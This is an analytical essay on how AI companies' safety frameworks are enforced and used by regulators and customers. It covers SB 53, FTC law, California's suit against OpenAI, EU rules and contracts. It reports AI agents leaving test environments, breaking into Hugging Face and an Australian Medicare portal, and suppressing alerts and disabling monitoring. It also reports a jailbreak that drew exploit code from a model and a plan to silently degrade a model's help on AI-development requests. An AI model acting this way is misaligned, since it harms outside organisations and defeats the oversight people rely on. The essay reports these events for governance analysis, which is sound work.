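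A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Five concern the risks directly: capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and internal use of the company's models. The other five are industry standards, reviews before deployment, updates to the framework, incident response and internal governance.

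The law requires a company only to describe its approach. It does not set thresholds, prescribe safeguards or require a commitment to pause, so a company could comply by setting a threshold that no model will reach for years. But once the company publishes its framework, it has a legal duty to follow it.

The framework must address catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines more broadly than some companies do. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, for example, is far higher. SB 53 covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

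SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. This rule would have made it harder for Google to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. The law has no general exception for "experimental" releases, though it exempts access that a company gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The dispute over Deep Think would be harder to settle, because each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

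Under SB 53, companies remain free to amend their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The six-month notice period in the earlier example made amending less attractive than waiting, but SB 53 adds little more than the work of writing an explanation, and it sets no standard for how good that explanation must be.

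Another provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company could break the law by honestly misreading its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether a company that ran a model for 90 days without a promised safeguard had committed one violation or 90.

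No official routinely inspects companies to see whether they are following their frameworks. The state relies partly on employees to report violations. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who speaks candidly to an embedded evaluator may have less protection than one who goes straight to the government, although other laws might help.

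### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had released it without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required at that level. These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

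OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra protections only for a model that combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

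The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not rule out this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any confusing rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous.

The allegation depends on what the framework required in February and how autonomous the model was. A court could answer the first question by reading the text. The second is technical, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. OpenAI's uncertainty about how to measure autonomy also makes it difficult for either side to prove its case. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, the model's autonomy does not matter, because the High cyber rating alone would have triggered the protections.

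OpenAI's clarification also exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 let the company announce its reading of the framework on the day of the release, too late for customers and officials to respond before the model was in use. OpenAI had 30 days to publish a justification if the clarification changed what the framework required, and did not have to publish one if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

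The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that it acted on the complaint in the rest of 2026. The office may have found no violation, or it may still have been investigating when the much larger problem of the Hugging Face break-in came up in July. Its silence leaves other companies without guidance on how precisely they must follow an unclear promise.

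### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, could apply to broken safety promises well before SB 53. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

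A company does not deceive people merely by changing its mind. Suppose it promises to pause at a certain threshold, sincerely intends to do so, and publicly withdraws the promise a year later. The original statement was true when the company made it, and customers know it no longer applies. A statement about present practice is riskier because it is false from the start if, for example, the company says it monitors every training run but monitors only half.

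Privacy cases show how the commission treats promises that a company breaks or rewrites. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' information and then offered the data for sale. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had rented out customers' details despite promising not to. Gateway then revised its policy to permit this and applied the revision to data it already held. The commission objected to the retroactive change as well as to the broken promise.

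The second case suggests a limit on rewriting AI frameworks. A hospital that bought access to a model because of a specific safeguard might have a complaint if the developer secretly removed it during the contract, but a much weaker one if the developer announced the change before the next contract. The general public has usually bought nothing based on the framework.

Materiality could be another obstacle. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with essays may not care how the developer would respond to a future model with dangerous virology capabilities. The commission presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company could try to show that its customers never read the framework.

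The Federal Trade Commission usually responds to a company's first broken promise by obtaining an order that forbids further deception, and a company that breaks the order can face heavy fines. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order.

On 30 September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* grouped this with other inquiries into the companies' cybersecurity practices. An investigation of those practices could cover safety promises, but its existence does not show that any company broke one.

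### California's case against OpenAI

State officials also turned to general consumer law after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about the intrusion under the state's deceptive trade practices law. California opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice also announced that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

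California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI had given assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks it missed signs that its agents had left their test environment, and it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

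The complaint's caption does not mention SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. The nuisance claim concerns harm to the community and does not require a broken promise.

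The state has practical reasons to prefer these older laws. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking a framework, while California wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so a defendant with more than 400 violations would owe more than SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the law behind the $2,500 penalties and a related one, in a case where each misleading piece of marketing material counted as a violation.

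The break-in also doesn't clearly fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of that definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. A later discovery may fit the definition better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

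OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour. Its point about other laboratories has some support, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. But that would not excuse OpenAI if it misdescribed its own monitoring. The company disclosed in August that it had not monitored every run with tools, which may help the state.

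No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. If California wins only on nuisance, the case will show that the state can punish dangerous testing regardless of what a company has promised. A win on misleading statements would matter more for pre-commitments because it would penalize companies for describing safeguards that do not exist, though it might also lead them to say less about their safeguards.

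### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of Grok. No executive from Amazon or Microsoft, which also publish safety frameworks, was among the six.

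The signatories promised "robust internal controls", and the accord also covers outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, so a company that ignores it risks criticism but not a fine.

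Most frameworks lacked board committees and outside auditors when SaferAI scored them, so the accord's call for both is useful. The accord's clearest result so far is OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators, which the company announced on the day California sued it.

The accord could still matter in court, because a company that publicly claims to have met it while lacking the controls it describes might be making a deceptive statement under the same laws California is using. But phrases such as "robust internal controls" are so vague that a prosecutor would need a more specific claim to disprove.

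### Who writes, who checks and who pays

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. The European Union leaves companies less freedom over what they promise:

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company, on ten required subjects | No routine check; the attorney general can investigate | Up to $1 million per violation |
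| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company, on subjects similar to California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315, mostly from January 2028 | The company, on required subjects | An independent auditor, every year | Civil action by the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act sets the duties, the Code sets the framework's contents, and the company chooses its thresholds | The European Commission's AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

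The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework, define levels of risk and state which levels it would accept. It must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act by other means.

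A European fine could also be far larger. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 percent is €1.5 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the Commission will use it vigorously.

Illinois made the most important change to California's design by requiring independent audits. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, an auditor will check each year whether a large developer is following its framework. The full report will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public will get a redacted summary. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* calls Illinois the first state to require such audits. SB 315 legally requires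 the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed.

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had a section on third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left audits out of SB 53. He predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

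Federal action threatens all three state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it when necessary. He meant that a breach would be embarrassing, but a company that chooses its own plan and can change it could also avoid a breach that way. A lawful framework could include xAI's promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, which would now be easy to enforce. It could instead say that xAI "may" consider such results, which would be almost impossible to enforce.

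If enforcement makes promises vaguer, frameworks should have become looser once companies expected SB 53. The timing only partly supports this idea. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with public goals and Risk Reports. A missed goal is much harder to prosecute than a broken commitment. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change and added reporting duties that gave the state more statements to check.

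Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their wording before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, when California could not yet fine them for breaking their frameworks. They might have been preparing for a law they expected, but companies evidently also write vague promises without the threat of a fine. OpenAI kept its April 2025 framework after SB 53 took effect, including the firm clause on halting development at the Critical level. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, it relied on a narrow reading of the text rather than rewriting it.

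Companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's complaint. The separation can be innocent, because a document that must satisfy several legislatures needs different contents from one that guides engineers. But it could also let a company keep its ambitious promises in a document it believes the state cannot enforce.

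That strategy might not work. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that the voluntary policy counts too. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them.

Companies have revised their frameworks too few times since January 2026 for anyone to separate the law's effect yet from the effects of competition or companies' changing views. Comparing large developers with companies below the $500 million threshold, which SB 53 does not require to follow a framework, would help. If only the large developers' promises became vaguer, the law would be a likely cause. But most of the smaller companies revise their frameworks too rarely for this comparison to show much at present.

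Minimum content rules are the most direct remedy. A legislature could require every framework to contain a measurable threshold for each major risk, a named decision-maker and a stated response if safeguards fail. Each company would still set its own thresholds. The EU's Code comes closer to this than the state laws do. The drawback is that if officials require the wrong measurement, every company will spend money on it, which is the risk that made legislators cautious in the first place.

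Audits also make it more likely that someone notices a breach. They help less with vague wording, because if a framework says a company "may" use a safeguard, an auditor has to pass the company whether or not it did. Responsible Care's audits had no discernible effect on emissions, which suggests that checking procedures alone is not enough. Illinois could reduce the problem of vague wording by having its auditors list the commitments they found too unclear to assess, as Homewood and colleagues recommended, and by including that list in the public summary.

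Legislators could also borrow the contract law rule that lets courts read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If SB 53 had contained this rule, OpenAI could not have gained by calling its own framework ambiguous, and would have had a reason to clarify it before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A company could still protect itself by making promises that are clear but weak, which only a minimum standard can prevent.

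## What governments and business customers learn from published commitments

A published promise gives officials a standard that the company has already accepted. Without one, an official who thinks a company released a model too early has to propose a standard, and the company can call it unreasonable. Because xAI had set a limit on lying by its models, anyone who saw the score for Grok Code Fast 1 could object to its release without first arguing about how much lying was too much.

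Officials also want to know which companies they can trust in the future. Seeing a company keep a promise helps them judge this only if a less trustworthy company would probably have broken it.

### What a kept promise reveals

In an example with invented figures, a regulator deals with 200 AI companies. Half are committed to safety, and the other half are opportunistic and keep promises only when it suits them. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it starts by assuming a 50 percent chance that any given company is committed.

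Some promises are easy to keep, such as publishing a summary of what a model can do. If 95 of the committed companies and 90 of the opportunistic ones keep such a promise, 51 percent of the companies that kept it are committed (95 of 185), so the regulator has learned almost nothing. A promise to delay a finished model is harder to keep, so perhaps 90 committed companies keep it but only 20 opportunistic ones do. In that case, 82 percent of the companies that kept it are committed (90 of 110).

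| | Cheap promise | Costly promise |
|---|---|---|
| Committed companies that keep it | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Opportunistic companies that keep it | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance that a company is committed if it keeps the promise | 51% | 82% |
| Chance that it is committed if it breaks the promise | 33% | 11% |

A company would have to keep 28 easy promises, each an independent test, to earn as much trust as by keeping one that is hard to keep. If every company keeps a promise, the regulator has no reason to change its view of any of them. For example, all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments reported what their models could do, so keeping that promise could not help officials tell them apart.

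The regulator also has to notice breaches. If it misses half of them, 95 committed companies and 60 opportunistic ones will appear to have kept the costly promise, and the regulator's belief that any one of them is committed will rise only to 61 percent.

Fines make a kept promise less informative. If the threat of a fine led 85 of the opportunistic companies to keep the costly promise, seeing a company keep it would again raise the regulator's belief to only 51 percent. The regulator would get the conduct it wanted but learn little about how those companies would behave where no law applied.

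### The UK's request of 2023

In September 2023, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit. The request covered nine areas, from plans for dangerous capabilities to controls on training data. The UK government lists policies from seven companies, although its announcement of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, left out Inflection. Officials hoped the answers would make companies more open and spread good practice, and they expected the new AI Safety Institute to take the discussion further.

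The government published the companies' answers without grading them, so outside researchers graded them. In a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' answers with the 42 practices the government had published the same day. They gave two points for a practice a company met, one if it might have met it and none if it failed. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 each, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

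Officials could have learned from the answers how far companies had got in planning for dangerous capabilities, and which ones to ask again in six months. Only Anthropic had published a framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one.

The overall scores are less informative, because they partly measure how well each company answered the questions. Anthropic lost points on data because it apparently thought the government was asking only about users' data. Amazon's answer was short. Meta lost points on misuse and security partly because it released its model weights openly, which makes many protections impossible. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too vague.

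None of the six met a practice that called for preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst cases of misuse, and none did particularly well at sharing information with government authorities. Both gaps became important in 2026.

*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called most of the government's requests fine but said company policies did not address some of the most important priorities. Even perfect answers would therefore have left officials with an incomplete picture.

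Voluntary requests also tend to produce the most information about the most open companies. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies for its 2026 safety index, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four were among the five with the lowest grades for their frameworks. Not responding may have lowered their grades, since the institute used the survey to supplement public documents.

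### What companies tell governments in private

Since 2023, governments have added ways to get information that the public does not receive. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

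California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual account of incidents, with details anonymised and combined. Outsiders therefore have no official record of how many reports companies filed in the law's first year, or of what officials did with them.

The EU's Code of Practice also distinguishes between what regulators and the public receive. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their full frameworks, normally within five business days of confirming them, and a report on the risks of each model. The public may see only summaries. The Commission also issued information requests in August 2026. These requests can be more useful to officials than a framework because officials can ask about whatever the company left out.

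In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic promised the US government more information. It said it would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to notify them "quickly" of patterns of misuse and of significant jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. "Quickly" is not a deadline, so officials could dispute a month's delay but would struggle to prove that a three-day delay broke the promise.

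Keeping some reports confidential protects security details and may make a company more candid about a near miss, because its account won't be made public. But when reports are private, only the government can punish a breach, because customers, journalists and rivals never hear about it. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials learned anything from the reports. If California received 50 alarming reports and ignored them all, the public might not find out for years.

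### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password.

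OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effects "relatively minor". The main dispute was over how OpenAI told the government.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing its agents' past activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It did not notify Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, when it emailed a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the intrusion for another week.

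According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said it had spent the month "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since its review covered billions of test and training runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But a company can give a warning before it has all the facts. European privacy law, for instance, generally requires companies to report serious breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours, but lets them supply the details later.

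OpenAI's main published commitments gave it no clear duty to tell Australia sooner:

- At Seoul it agreed to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". That promise concerned how it carried out its safety commitments, and its home government is American.
- The UK's 2023 list recommended telling the authorities when a model reached a capability threshold, which is a different event from a break-in.
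- SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to California, not to the organisation affected.
- In 2025 OpenAI had published a policy on reporting flaws that it finds in other organisations' software, but it deliberately left the timing open.

OpenAI's email resembled a report under that last policy. It described a "security vulnerability", but it also said that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files. The usual procedure for flaws that researchers find was badly suited to one that the company's own agent had already exploited.

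The case therefore shows a gap in OpenAI's promises more than a failure to keep them. If OpenAI had promised to notify any organisation within 72 hours of discovering that one of its models had broken in, the notice would have been due on 14 August, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could have said it was 27 days late. Instead, he had to argue that it took "way too long", without a deadline that OpenAI had accepted.

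Still, the disclosure did inform the government. Albanese said officials would investigate why their own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's review. The government set up a taskforce to review how agencies respond to AI incidents and to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. It also planned to move the portal's data to a newer system. Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

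The public learned about the break-in two weeks after the email. Messages between officials show that some worried OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready. Most details of the delays on both sides emerged only in November, when a minister released nearly 100 pages of correspondence at a senator's request. Voters had as much reason as officials to want that information, because it exposed faults in the government's procedures as well as OpenAI's.

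### What customers can learn from a framework

A customer can read a framework to learn which dangers might delay a model or limit what it does. For example, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High cyber capability, so a customer could expect such a model to refuse some security work. Customers can also learn from the clauses on pausing and withdrawal that access to a model may not last.

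A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes needs more practical information, such as how often the safeguards will block harmless requests, how much warning it will get before losing access, and whether a substitute will be available. Customers have to look for these details in launch announcements, technical documentation and contracts, and sometimes they learn them only when something stops working.

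Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is an example of how scattered the information can be. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that if its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the announcement's promise that users would be told whenever this happened.

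The default was different for businesses that connected their own software to the model. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a flagged request returned a refusal, which their software had to recognise and handle. The system marked the response as successful, so a program that checked only for errors could miss the refusal.

Another restriction appeared only in the model's system card. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective, without telling the user, when it detected requests to help develop frontier language models. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, described a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. The episode suggests that at least some customers read safety documents closely, and that publishing them can change what a company does. It also suggests that customers who read only the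 main announcement may not know what they are buying.

Fable's safeguards also required customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A bank with strict rules on keeping client information might care far more about this requirement than about any capability threshold.

### When Fable 5 went offline

Three days after the launch, customers lost access to the model altogether. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. It had almost no warning of the order and gave customers no useful notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government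 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the suspension that day and apologised for the disruption.

The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could do the same, and argued that such a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model. The government had not explained its concern in detail, so customers could not judge whether it knew of something more serious.

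Customers could not have predicted this from Anthropic's framework, because the framework covers when Anthropic would restrict a model, and in this case the government decided. Anthropic observed that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If officials adopted such a scale and published the score at which they would intervene, customers could judge the risk of an interruption much better.

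Access to Fable returned on 1 July, although customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there. The restored version had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm advised customers to identify every tool that might call the suspended models, including tools that switched automatically to the newest version. It warned that even moving to another Claude model might require customers to recheck their data rules and promises to their own clients. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US also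 asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### What the contracts said

Anthropic's contract allowed it to suspend access if the law prohibited the service, if there was a risk to the service, or if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepted no liability for resulting losses. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the clause in *Unilateral Suspension Right* a month before the order. It found clauses of this type at 263 of the 352 platforms it examined.

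The amount of notice depends heavily on why a customer loses access. Anthropic's figures here come from late 2026, and OpenAI's from an agreement dated May 2025:

| Event | Notice to customers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic retires a publicly released model | At least 60 days |
| Anthropic ends a contract without a particular reason | 30 days |
| Anthropic suspends access | "Reasonable efforts" to give written notice, with no fixed period |
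| An OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do | An email, after which the customer has five business days to give notice that it is leaving |
| OpenAI suspends access | Reasonable efforts to warn customers first, but none if necessary |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. The page covers planned retirements but not suspensions, so it does not promise a year's access, though a customer could easily read it that way.

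Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lists several documents as part of the contract, including the usage policy and data processing rules, but not the Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer would therefore find it hard to claim that a broken safety promise breached the contract. The terms also say that neither party counts as the drafter, which seems intended to prevent courts from reading ambiguous wording against Anthropic. If a customer did win a claim, the contract generally limits damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits.

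Companies can put promises about safeguards into a contract, as OpenAI did in the May 2025 agreement. It promised to follow a set of security measures for its services. If it materially weakened them overall, a customer could end the contract by giving notice within five business days. Customers could see independent audit reports on OpenAI's security once a year, on written request. These promises protect customers' data, and buyers ask about that protection and can check it. A similar clause could let a customer leave if a developer lowered the safeguards in its safety framework.

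That agreement was no longer current when OpenAI released Astra. ConductAtlas records that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What customers knew about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's customers had some warning of the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, and lost nothing they already had. On 1 September, the company announced that only selected testers would get the full cyber features. It said the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name those organisations (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, it began releasing a version that refused "advanced cybersecurity tasks", first to selected organisations. Fortune reported that other paying customers would get this version "in the coming days". By 8 September, AWS was offering Astra to its own cloud customers.

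This was enough notice for most businesses, since none could yet have built anything on Astra. It was less useful to a security company that had planned its next product around the model. Such a company could have guessed from OpenAI's framework that a Critical rating would bring restrictions, but not which tasks Astra would refuse or who would qualify for full access. A right to leave when an update makes a service worse might not have helped, because Astra was a new model and the older ones remained available.

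OpenAI told business customers about Astra's Critical rating and said it had added automated checks to block harmful responses. The safety summary was probably more useful to an ordinary business. In it, OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in tests of realistic office work. It also said Astra was better at resisting prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that outsiders plant in a document or web page to hijack the model. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the results concern risks that customers face every day.

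### Documents written for customers

The EU's AI Act requires information closer to what businesses need. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for downstream providers, the companies that build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain what a model can and cannot do, which uses the developer permits, how to integrate the model and what kinds of data went into it. Developers that sign the Code of Practice's transparency chapter also agree to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

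This information should help a software company decide whether a model suits its product and whether the product will comply with European law. It is much less useful for predicting an interruption, because the required contents do not include the circumstances in which the developer would restrict or withdraw the model. The duty protects only companies that build AI systems, so an accountancy firm whose staff only use a chatbot has no equivalent right.

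The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models and business practices. Its third edition, from December 2025, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That edition used new indicators and added several secretive companies, so the fall does not mean each company became that much less open. Developers disclosed least about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

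A safety framework is a poor guide to how much a company will tell its customers. IBM has never published one but came first with 95 points, while xAI has one and tied for last with 14. IBM may tell its customers so much about its models because it sells mainly to businesses.

### Whether buyers pay attention

There is very little evidence that buyers choose a model because of its developer's safety framework. The most relevant figures come from surveys about purchasing in general. In 2024 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers. About 46 percent cited security and safety as a reason for switching models, slightly more than cited price or performance. But "security and safety" could mean protecting company data, avoiding embarrassing answers or preventing a biological attack. Most buyers were probably thinking of the first two. The survey is also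 old for such a fast-moving market.

Customers have more reason to worry about ordinary failures than about a pause over catastrophic risk. In April 2026, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts suddenly lost access to all of them. According to Tom's Hardware, the cause appears to have been a false alarm in an automated system, and the company could appeal only through an online form. A buyer trying to avoid this would learn more from a supplier's support terms than from its capability thresholds.

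Contracts that included the frameworks would be the best evidence that buyers valued them. Anthropic's standard terms allow changes that both parties sign, so a large customer could ask for notice before any safety restriction, or for the right to leave if Anthropic weakened its policy. Companies rarely publish such contracts, so these clauses may already exist without outsiders knowing.
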